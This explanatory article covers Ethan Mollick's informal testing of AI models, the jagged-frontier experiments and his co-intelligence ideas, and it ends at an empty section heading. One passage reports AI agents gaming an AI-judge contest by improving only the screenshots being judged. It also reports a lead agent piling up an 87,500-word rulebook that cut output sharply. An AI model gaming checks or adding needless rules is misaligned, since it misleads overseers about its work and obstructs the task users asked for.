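# Ethan Mollick on the jagged frontier and co-intelligence with AI

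## Who Ethan Mollick is and how he judges AI systems

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor of management at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. He studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work, entrepreneurship and education, and he explains AI to a general audience in a newsletter and two books. He is best known for two ideas. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks AI handles well and tasks it handles badly, which does not match how hard the tasks seem to people. "Co-intelligence" was his 2024 term for a person and a chatbot working together, with the person guiding the chatbot and checking its work. Both ideas draw on experiments he ran with co-authors and, much less formally, on about four years of trying out the leading AI models as they appeared and publishing what he saw.

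### Career, newsletter and books

Mollick earned a bachelor's degree at Harvard and an MBA and doctorate at MIT's Sloan School, and he co-founded a startup before becoming an academic. His faculty page, Wharton's *Ethan Mollick*, lists a good deal of research on how new companies begin and who funds them. He and Jason Greenberg studied crowdfunded companies and found that those with a single founder survived longer than those with a team. He and Valentina Assenova studied how the share of women among players of a live fundraising game changed who got money. The researchers had randomly assigned the 27,082 players to be founders or venture capitalists.

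Mollick has also spent much of his career making games like that one. For nearly a decade he helped build Wharton Interactive, a group that makes simulations for teaching business skills. He now co-directs the Generative AI Labs at Wharton, which build prototypes and study how AI can help people. He and his colleagues have described one prototype, PitchQuest, in which students practise pitching to investors while AI systems act as mentor, role-player and evaluator.

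His newsletter, One Useful Thing, made him known outside business schools. He first wrote there about OpenAI's GPT-3 model in November 2022, a few days before the company released ChatGPT. By September 2024 the newsletter had 175,000 subscribers, according to TIME's *Ethan Mollick* (2024), an interview published when the magazine named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, Mollick says that he writes every post himself and asks an AI for feedback only after he completes a draft. His two books on AI, *Co-Intelligence* (2024) and its successor, *Co-Existence* (October 20, 2026), both became New York Times bestsellers.

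### How he tests models

Mollick mostly tests large language models and products that contain them. A large language model is an AI system trained to predict text. It computes which word or piece of a word is likely to follow the words so far, adds one, and repeats. With enough training, it can answer questions, write, and use software tools. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person prompting it at each one. In *Sign of the future*, his April 2026 One Useful Thing review of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Mollick asks readers to distinguish between the model, the app people use to reach it, and the "harness", meaning the tools the model can use and how it connects to them. His verdicts usually cover all three at once, since he judges the finished work.

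Mollick tests AI systems by hand because, in his view, nobody has written a manual for them. In July 2023 he complained that no AI lab seemed to have provided any user documentation, a remark the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. A year later Mollick advised people to keep an "impossibility list" of things AI could not yet do and to try every new model on it. He told TIME that a person needs about ten hours with a leading model to get a feel for it.

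His own tests are eccentric. He gives a new model a large and often vague assignment, looks at the result, and replies with something like "make it better". He reuses some assignments for years. He has twice given models his old crowdfunding data and asked for an original academic paper. He has also asked many models for an isochrone map, which shows how far a traveller can get from a city in a given time, and he repeatedly asks models to depict otters.

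The otter test began on a flight with failing wifi, when Mollick typed "otter on a plane using wifi" into an image generator. His June 2025 One Useful Thing post, *The recent history of AI in 32 otters*, arranges the results by year. Most of the images came from Midjourney, a diffusion model, which starts from random static and refines the whole picture at once over dozens of steps. At the start of 2022 the prompt produced melted fur. By the end of that year it produced a recognisable otter with too many fingers and a strange keyboard. The 2023 otter looked like a photograph, though the keyboard and the plane's windows were still wrong. By 2025 he rated the photorealism excellent.

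He also asked language models to draw the otter in TikZ, a mathematical language for scientific diagrams. TikZ is so ill-suited to pictures that a model has few examples to copy. GPT-4 did badly, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drew a recognisable scene with the otter sitting on the wing. Newer systems let the language model build an image itself, patch by patch, instead of passing the request to a diffusion model, which gave Mollick much finer control over the details. By April 2026 he was asking OpenAI's image model for the first page of an academic paper about the otter test, and for a gallery of airborne otters in the styles of Klimt, Rothko and Rembrandt with readable labels. In October 2026 he said the test "has fallen".

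That verdict is a judgement by eye, because the test never had a pass mark. For the 2025 comparison, Mollick showed the best of the first four attempts at each image. He says so openly, but this can make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model gets the picture right with probability $p$, the chance of at least one good picture in four is $1-(1-p)^4$. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would look successful about 76% of the time.

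### His verdicts, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

On March 14, 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Mollick posted that the model had scored 90% on the bar exam and 99% on the verbal part of the GRE. The blog Learning Ecosystems reproduced these results. Within two weeks, he ran his own trial, giving himself 30 minutes to do a business project with AI tools, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He got as far as a scripted promotional video with a synthetic voice. He estimated that the same work would have taken a team and "maybe days", Fortune (2023) reported.

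The next large jump he saw was OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, the first widely available model to work through a problem at length before answering. He gave it eight clues from a very hard crossword, a task that a model cannot solve if it must commit to each word as it goes. The model spent 108 seconds trying and rejecting answers but failed because it read "Galaxy cluster" as astronomy when the clue meant apps on a Samsung Galaxy phone. Once Mollick supplied that answer, it solved the rest but added a clue that was not in the puzzle. In One Useful Thing, he summarized the model as "amazing, still limited", and he kept using Anthropic's Claude for comments on his writing style.

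In 2025 Mollick shifted his attention to systems that do research and write software from instructions in ordinary English. *Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3*, published in One Useful Thing that November, describes how he gave Google's Gemini 3 a folder of his newsletter posts and asked for a website that listed his predictions and checked them. The agent proposed a plan, searched the web, built the site and tested it in his browser. He then gave it the crowdfunding files. It recovered corrupted data, chose its own research question, invented a measure of how unusual a project was, and produced a 14-page paper after a couple of vague prompts. Mollick compared the paper to the work of a competent graduate student, with a good idea but some weak statistics and theories that went beyond the evidence. Five months later GPT-5.5 did the same job in four prompts, and he found no obvious errors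 but thought the hypothesis was dull.

In June 2026, Claude Fable was the first model to make a useful isochrone map. Mollick (2026) recounts in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that it started other AI models to do the research, retrieved more than 2,200 flights along with rail timetables and road speeds, and wrote the code while they worked. When he complained that remote places had only estimates, it found out how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island. He called the model a "very real leap" over everything he had used, but was uneasy at how little of the process he had done or understood.

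By September he was writing that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". In one example from Mollick (2026), *The Overhang*, Astra turned a 1977 text adventure into a 3D game. In another, it made an animated trailer for Mollick's book *Co-Existence* in 45 minutes with Blender, a professional 3D modelling program he had not known it could operate. In November he judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" artificial general intelligence.

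Mollick also turns these trials into buying advice. His *Sitemap* of his 2024 posts includes two guides to choosing a model, and he published two more in February and July 2026.

### "The worst AI you will ever use"

Mollick concludes from these reviews, as he first claimed in *Co-Intelligence*, that whatever AI a person is using now is the worst they will ever use. Mollick (2026) checked this claim against the record in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, published the day his second book came out. GPT-4 was the best model in the world from early 2023 to early 2024. Since then, 20 models have held the lead, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. By his count, 180 models now beat the original GPT-4, and 19 of those run on a smartphone. The cost of one correct answer on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents.

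Mollick also cites a figure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Mollick wrote that this figure rose from four minutes to 17 hours by April 2026, which is about eight doublings. Then, he wrote, "the benchmark ran out", because METR could no longer measure the best models accurately with its existing methods. He added that other studies suggest the figure might now be 17 weeks of work, or more.

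How much real work such figures represent is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam criticizes forecasters who extend the curve, though he grants that the real-world abilities are impressive. But the gap also matters for Mollick's description of the METR figure as the amount of human work an AI can do, because work inside a company is messier than a benchmark task.

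In *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* (One Useful Thing, January 2024), Mollick considered whether AI is improving so quickly that some projects are better delayed. A trip to Barnard's Star, for example, would take 12,000 years with present rockets but perhaps fifty with a fusion drive, so later crews would overtake one that left today. If a project takes time $T(w)$ when started after a wait of $w$, waiting finishes it sooner when $w + T(w) < T(0)$. Mollick thought two of his own projects met this condition. He had spent years on a board game that led teams through generating ideas and on software for building teaching simulations, and GPT-4 could then do much of what each was for with a prompt.

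He hedged the argument heavily. He warned that people who wait do not learn, may never start, and may be counting on progress that stalls. He doubted he could have got an AI to build a teaching game if he had not built such games himself, and he would not let the calculation stop him from doing anything he wanted to do. A stronger objection came from a reader, who commented under the post that a software project, unlike a starship, can change engines on the way. It can switch to a new model the week it appears and keep its data and its understanding of the problem. That seems right, and it means the argument for waiting applies only to work that a better model would make worthless, such as custom tools built around an old model's limits.

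### Single prompts, early access and money

A successful demonstration shows that a model can do a task but gives little evidence of how often it will succeed. Mollick mostly reports one run of each task, picks the tasks himself, and uses his own expertise to guide the model. He concedes the last point in *The Overhang*, where he says he knew enough about the old game and his own book to see where the AI had gone wrong. Repeated runs expose unreliability that a selection of good results hides. A reader of his GPT-5.5 review, for example, asked 12 systems, over 29 runs, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away when the car is dirty, and reported 6 passes and 10 outright failures.

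*What's Wrong with This Picture?*, a blog post, argues that polish could lead Mollick to miss a glaring flaw in AI output. The blogger reran one of his prompts, which asked for otter scientists explaining the otter test at a whiteboard, beside a wall of photographs of otters on planes using laptops. In the image Mollick had published, the diagrams did not match their captions and some of the otters held phones or tablets. Of the four pictures the blogger compared, only the plainest met the whole request. The blogger said polish had also led Mollick to miss a flaw in Gemini 3's crowdfunding paper, whose abstract contradicted its title. This criticism is more useful than calling him an AI booster because anyone can check it against the image.

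Mollick has interests that could raise suspicion of boosterism. He had early access to o1-preview, GPT-5.5, Fable and Fable 5.2. He advises startups and other organisations, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that he talks regularly with leaders of the AI industry. Since at least 2024, he has repeatedly said that he takes no money from any AI lab and that OpenAI did not see his reviews of its models before he published them. The cardiologist Eric Topol vouched for this independence in his notes to *Ethan Mollick on AI* (2026), a recorded conversation between the two. Mollick also reports failures in his reviews, and has repeatedly criticised AI's long-form fiction as flat.

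Early access is still a favour that a lab can withdraw, and for a few days hardly anyone outside the company can contradict Mollick. The cost of testing can prolong that period. The education writer Stephen Downes found the tests of Fable 5.2 convincing, but he added in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) that he could not afford to repeat them and was assuming Mollick was honest, which he thought was fair.

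## The jagged frontier: where AI helps and where it misleads

### Two meanings of the frontier

Mollick and eight co-authors introduced the jagged frontier in a working paper in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026. That version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland et al., 2026), defines a task as inside the frontier if people do it better with AI than alone, and outside it if they do it worse with AI. The frontier is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on either side of it, even within one piece of work.

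Mollick now mostly uses the term for what an AI can do by itself. On a map illustrating Mollick (2026), *Co-Existence*, distance from the centre shows how hard a task is for a person, and a ragged wall encloses what AI does well. The wall encloses winning a gold medal at the Math Olympiad, which is far from the centre, but not reliably counting the objects in a picture or knowing when to say "I don't know", which are both near it. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives the example of an AI that made up a Venmo address for payments and sold metal objects at a loss while running a small shop for Anthropic's staff.

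These two meanings don't always coincide. People may notice and ignore an AI's bad answer, so that it does no harm, or overrule a good one and get no benefit from it. Testing the AI alone therefore cannot show whether people work better with it. The original paper blurs the distinction a little, because the researchers chose their tasks by checking in advance what the AI could do.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

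The researchers worked with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. Both AI groups used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. The consultants had a reason to try hard, since the firm praised the top 20% to their supervisors and denied the bottom 5% a recognition that counted towards bonuses.

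About half of them, 385 people, developed a shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such work from simple prompts. Three business students, who did not know which consultants had used AI, graded each answer.

The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers and BCG designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply pasted in the materials. The groups' averages were as follows:

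| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Across the two AI groups, consultants completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks than those without AI, worked 25.1% faster and scored about 32% higher on quality. The original graders were business students, who might be easy to impress, so the researchers also hired graders with experience in footwear design. The advantage from AI shrank to between 12% and 14% when these graders judged the creativity of single shoe ideas, but it was larger than in the original grading when they graded all 18 tasks. The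 overall gain in quality therefore looks solid, though the gain in creativity is more modest.

On the brand case, AI made the consultants worse. The percentages correspond to 109 correct answers out of 129 without AI, 84 out of 119 with GPT-4, and 75 out of 125 with GPT-4 and the overview. Pooling the AI groups gives

$$\frac{84+75}{119+125} = 65.2\%, \qquad 84.5 - 65.2 = 19.3 \text{ percentage points}, \qquad \frac{19.3}{84.5} \approx 23\%.$$

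The paper's abstract describes AI users as "19% less likely" to be right, but the body correctly calls this 19 percentage points. A fall of 19% would have left 68.4% of them correct. The abstract's 12.2% gain in completed tasks is a relative change, equal to about 10 percentage points, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% to 34.8%.

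The consultants who had received the prompting overview did worst. They scored 10.6 points lower than those with GPT-4 alone, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence that the overview did harm. The overview group also finished fastest. Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the errors to over-reliance on the AI, which is consistent with the shorter times.

The errors are more worrying because graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged them by how well they read would have had more trouble spotting the mistakes.

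### Does AI help weaker workers most?

On the shoe tasks, consultants with lower baseline scores gained more from AI, a pattern often called skill leveling. The better-known figures, from the 2023 working paper, are gains of 43% for weaker performers and 17% for stronger ones. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports the published version's figures as 31% for the bottom half and 11% for the top half.

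Part of this gap may be a statistical artefact. The figures seem to compare AI users with their own baseline scores, and the researchers used the same scores to decide who was weak. Someone who is in the bottom half because of a bad day on the baseline will probably do better next time, with or without AI. This regression to the mean could be large, because an extra point on the baseline predicted only about 0.17 extra points on the shoe tasks. Comparing AI users with the control group within each half would be a cleaner test.

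Dell'Acqua and colleagues discuss three other studies that disagree about who benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of less skilled customer-support workers but made almost no difference to the most skilled. When Choi and Schwarcz gave law students AI in exams, the weakest improved greatly while the strongest got worse. But Otis and colleagues found that AI advice to small-business owners in Kenya helped high performers and tended to hurt low performers.

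A plausible explanation is that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers when they can use its answers with little change. A customer support worker can send a suggested reply, but a business owner has to work out which advice suits the business. If that is right, whether AI narrows the gap depends on the task. None of these studies tested AI agents.

### What one failed task can show

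The brand case shows that AI can make skilled people worse at work they know well. It cannot show how often this happens. Suppose a share $s$ of the tasks in a job lies outside the frontier, and AI raises performance by $g$ on the tasks inside and lowers it by $l$ on those outside. The net effect is

$$(1-s)\,g - s\,l.$$

The researchers estimated $g$ from 18 tasks and $l$ from one, and they had no way to estimate $s$. They had revised the tasks through several rounds of testing to make sure each set fell on the intended side of the frontier. They acknowledge that having only one task outside the frontier is a limitation, and they disclose that their preregistration, the plan they filed before the experiment, did not mention the jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail.

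Broader evidence suggests the pattern extends beyond one case. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments and conclude that a person and an AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis as evidence that AI helps more with creating content than with making decisions. But most of the experiments used simple classifiers that predate modern language models, and their results varied greatly.

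Models have also improved a great deal since 2023. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on 615 questions from 238 business-school cases, using checklists drawn from the instructors' solutions. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model the consultants used, earned 63.9% of the available credit. GPT-5.4 earned 87.2% and Claude Fable 5 earned 88.0%. There were only 43 questions on which all three main models earned 70% or less.

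The results are weaker if an answer must satisfy every item on its checklist. GPT-4 Turbo managed this on 13.2% of questions, GPT-5.4 on 47.6% and Fable 5 on 50.9%. Patel and colleagues warn that this standard can be unreasonably strict, since an instructor might give a good mark to an answer that leaves something out. But it is the more relevant measure for a problem like the brand case, where missing a single detail reversed the conclusion. The models also did worst at identifying business opportunities, which is close to what the brand case required. The three main models averaged 70.9% at this task.

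Given these scores, a current model would probably mislead fewer consultants than GPT-4 did. This is unconfirmed, because Patel and colleagues tested the AI without a person using it. They also used an AI grader, and their checklists had no penalty for false statements on points they did not list.

### From Jagged AGI to bottlenecks

In April 2025, after OpenAI released o3 and Google released Gemini 2.5, Mollick applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *On Jagged AGI*. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Mollick said he did not know whether these models were AGI but thought people could credibly see them as "Jagged AGI". In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Mollick described Jagged AGI as superhuman in enough areas to change how people live and work, but so unreliable that it often takes human expertise to find out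 where it works.

After showing o3 fail a brainteaser, Mollick argues that this failure does not cancel the model's success on much harder ones, in an extract asator reproduces in *Ist ChatGPT o3 schon klüger als wir alle?* This is a fair point about ability, but it is less reassuring to someone who needs to rely on the model, since people who expect it to get easy questions right will not check those answers.

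Mollick took up the practical consequences that December in *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing. He was responding to the writer Tomas Pueyo, who argued that AI keeps improving while human ability stays roughly fixed, so AI will eventually outperform people even at the tasks it does relatively badly. Mollick replied that some weaknesses may persist even as AI improves in other areas. His main example was memory, because language models do not permanently learn from new tasks.

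He also argued that a small weakness can stop AI from taking over a large job. In two days, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are rigorous summaries of medical research. They estimated that this would normally take 12 work-years. The AI was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data, so the job still needed an expert. Mollick calls such obstacles bottlenecks, and some have nothing to do with AI's abilities. For example, faster drug discovery does not make patients in a clinical trial respond sooner.

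AI can improve suddenly when labs concentrate on one weakness that is holding everything else back. Mollick calls such a weakness a "reverse salient", a term he borrows from the historian Thomas Hughes. Language models could already summarise a book, for instance, but they had to build slides out of computer code, and the slides were dull. Once Google's image model could draw readable text, its NotebookLM app could produce each slide as a picture. Mollick advises people to watch the bottlenecks rather than the benchmarks.

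### Fable 5.2 and the gaps in taste and judgment

By November 2026 Mollick had firmer views on AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines it as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. He called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this definition, and wrote that its jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

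To test how general the model's abilities were, he told it to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter to tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It then read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the trial before the business opened because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return, so the trial didn't show whether the model could run the business it had planned. The model estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

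He also asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, and to make it fun. The model built a website covering 35 major works and used other AI agents as critics and fact-checkers. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered, the model wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about the poem. It had not found any of these problems itself, though it fixed each one within minutes of being told about it.

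*沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a larger project that went wrong in a similar way. Mollick had Fable 5.2 direct teams of agents to build 3D worlds, and they made 328 in two days. Some were poor, and three teams had each built a whirlwind of animals, so he told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. They set up a contest in which AI judges voted on whether a new version beat the old one in 12 screenshots. Teams began to improve only what the screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, then added a rule for every new problem and never removed one. After 12 days, the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words. Daily output had dropped from hundreds of worlds to about ten, and it recovered to more than 30 only after Mollick set up a separate team of agents to act as management consultants.

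The model made the same mistake in a research paper, which grew to 182 pages because the model answered each criticism with another analysis. Its critics and judges found many individual faults, but none checked whether the paper had become too long or lost its purpose. Mollick thinks a large part of expertise is knowing when your own work is not good enough.

It is hard to say whether these are failures of the AI. Mollick admits that his instruction to "polish" was vague and that he could not always tell a gap in taste from his own failure to explain what he wanted. He could test this by giving human experts the same brief and having judges compare the results blind. His trials do suggest that agents may not narrow the gap between less and more skilled people the way chatbots sometimes did. His feedback mattered more as projects got longer, and someone who knew less about poetry might have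 accepted the AI's confident readings.

### Simple errors and the shape of jaggedness

Mollick's claim that simple errors are no longer the problem is too strong for AI models in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026), published the same month, tests models on 2,876 short questions about images that ordinary people can answer reliably, and leading models showed consistent weaknesses. These results fit the map in *Co-Existence*, where counting objects is still outside the frontier, better than they fit Mollick's remark about Fable 5.2.

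Even rare errors add up when someone uses a model repeatedly. For example, if a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets five tries in a row right is $0.97^5 \approx 86\%$.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why users can meet more failures than an average score suggests. He compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge that is safe near its pylons and sags between them. If half the gaps between pylons are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres long, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long gaps, so the average gap they experience is

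$$\frac{2\times 2 + 8\times 8}{2+8} = 6.8 \text{ metres}.$$

A person who can tolerate gaps of up to 6 metres would wrongly trust the bridge if they saw only the average. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the bridge safer but proportionally just as uneven. Gans also shows the value of knowing where the pylons are, since a user who can see them can cross the short gaps and avoid the long ones. BCG's consultants did not know where AI was reliable, and they did not learn this from a general lesson in prompting.

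In Gans's bridge analogy, AI improves at everything at once, whereas Mollick expects labs to find and fix its weakest areas, which could reduce jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to measure jaggedness. The method scores a model on each task by how many standard deviations it is above or below the human average, caps extreme scores, and takes the standard deviation of the results as a "jaggedness index". A model that beats people by the same margin on every task has an index of zero.

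In a worked example by Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91 because the weaker skill had improved more. They offer this only as an illustration. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the scores, and a third task on which the newer model did badly could reverse the trend.

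## Co-intelligence: sharing work with AI and delegating it

### Four rules for working with a chatbot

Mollick wrote *Co-Intelligence* for people using chatbots whose strengths and weaknesses nobody had mapped for their particular jobs. The book gives them four rules:

- Always invite AI to the table. People should try AI on everything they do, within legal and ethical limits, because they cannot otherwise find out where it helps.
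- Be the human in the loop. A person should check or direct the AI's work before it takes effect, because models make confident mistakes and people stop paying attention when a model is usually right. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with a worse one.
- Treat AI like a person, but tell it what kind of person it is. Models learn from human writing, so a role and some context steer them away from generic answers.
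- Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use. Models have kept improving, so a limit that someone found last year may be gone.

In Sana's 2026 podcast interview *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era*, Mollick recommends treating AI like a person, though he knows this is contentious and calls it a "cardinal sin". He finds he can predict a model's behaviour better by thinking of it as an obscure colleague with foibles than as ordinary software.

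He also proposed a standard for deciding when an imperfect AI is worth using, which he called the "best available human": whether the best AI a person can currently use would do better than the best human they can reach. For example, a first-time founder who has no access to investors or a veteran mentor should compare a chatbot's advice with what friends and relatives would say. This standard is sensible, but it judges only the advice, and people also have to use advice well. In the Kenyan experiment, AI advice tended to hurt the weaker business owners.

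### Does a person with AI beat either alone?

Mollick's case for co-intelligence runs roughly as follows:

1. AI's limits are uneven, and nobody has documented them for most jobs.
2. People who know a job well can find those limits cheaply by trying AI on their own work.
3. A person working with AI does better than either would alone.
4. So people should use AI widely and check what it produces.

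Experts can experiment with AI with little effort because they can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Mollick told Sana that no department at OpenAI is working out what AI can do for a supply chain manager at a German carmaker, so the manager has to find out.

The claim that a person and an AI together do better than either alone is much less well supported. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, the combination often did worse than the better of the two. Combining them helped when people alone outperformed the AI, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

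Mollick and six co-authors identified three styles of working with AI in the chat logs of the 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants who had used GPT-4 on the brand case. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the styles by who decides what needs doing and who decides how to do it.

| Style | Share of consultants | Who decides what | Who decides how | Skills gained |
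|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Person | Largely AI | Using AI |
| Centaur | 14% | Person | Person | Knowledge of the subject |
| Self-automator | 27% | AI | AI | Neither |

Cyborgs worked with the AI throughout, breaking the case into steps and challenging its answers. Centaurs did the analysis themselves and used AI for specific tasks. One asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel, according to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Self-automators pasted in all the material and used what the AI produced, and 44% of them changed nothing.

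Centaurs gave the right answer most often. Cyborgs and centaurs wrote equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote weaker ones. Being in the loop didn't protect some cyborgs from the AI's mistakes. They asked it to check its work, as careful users should, but its confident justification persuaded them to accept a wrong answer.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the original experiment because the consultants chose their own styles. Centaurs may have been more accurate because they were already better analysts, and there were only about 34 of them (14% of 244). Candelon and colleagues also compare them only with other AI users, whereas 84.5% of the consultants without AI had answered correctly. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, the findings about skill rest on the logs and follow-up interviews. These sources can show that a consultant looked up a formula, but not that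 they could still use it a month later.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

In *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick described AI as something like a colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, tested how much of a colleague's contribution AI can replace. Between May and July 2024, the researchers ran one-day online workshops at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble and analysed the work of 791 professionals on real product problems from their own business units.

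The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. Expert graders scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which had involved AI.

| Result | Alone, no AI | Pair, no AI | Alone with AI | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People or pairs | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
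| Quality, in standard deviations above working alone without AI | 0 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Proposals in the top tenth | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Average length in words | 381 | 412 | 886 | 925 |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. AI raised the quality of individual work by about 9.6%, but its effect on pairs was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI wrote the most proposals in the top tenth, though their lead over pairs without AI could also be due to chance (p = 0.19).

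The researchers used these gaps to estimate how much of the benefit came from replacing a colleague. AI added 0.37 standard deviations for people alone and 0.15 for people who already had a partner. Since

$$\frac{0.15}{0.37} \approx 40\%,$$

about 40% of the benefit to a lone worker was help that a pair could also use, and the other 60% stood in for a partner. They call this split indicative, and it is very rough because the 0.15 might be noise.

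AI also helped people work outside their specialism. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Employees who rarely developed new products performed about as well working alone with AI as pairs that included someone who regularly developed them. People using AI also reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety, but a one-day workshop cannot show whether that lasts.

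Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as those written without it, so graders may have rewarded length. The researchers found no link between length and quality among the proposals written without AI, but those were much shorter. A better reason to trust the result is that AI also improved the five short ideas each person or pair listed before choosing one to develop.

The experiment cannot show that a person with AI beats AI alone, because the researchers did not test AI alone. In many proposals, AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences, so it is unclear how much the people added. AI may have made people worse at choosing between ideas. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about 50% of the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time. The final proposals made with AI were still better because those participants had better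 ideas to choose from.

### Good ideas that resemble each other

A company looking for a new product also needs its ideas to differ from each other. Mollick worked on this problem with Lennart Meincke, Christian Terwiesch, Karan Girotra, Gideon Nave and Karl Ulrich, and summarizes their results in a One Useful Thing post on AI agency. AI produced more commercially viable ideas than groups of people did, but its ideas were very similar to each other.

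This matters because a company usually wants only the best idea in a batch. Suppose the ideas vary in quality with standard deviation $\sigma$ around an average $\mu$, and any two have a correlation of $\rho$ in quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of $n$ ideas has an expected quality of

$$\mu + c_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $c_n$ grows with the number of ideas. If similar ideas tend to succeed or fail together, with $\rho = 0.75$, the benefit of having a whole batch is half what it would be with independent ideas. AI can still win if its average is high enough, which may be why it did well at Procter & Gamble.

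Better prompts restore much of the variety. In earlier work, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch got the most varied ideas by telling the model to list short ideas, revise them to be bolder and more different, and then write them up. Mollick says such methods bring variety close to human levels, but people still come up with many types of ideas that AI does not. Individual users might never notice the lack of variety, since each sees only their own list, but it becomes visible when a whole company or industry asks the same model.

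### Do prompt tricks work?

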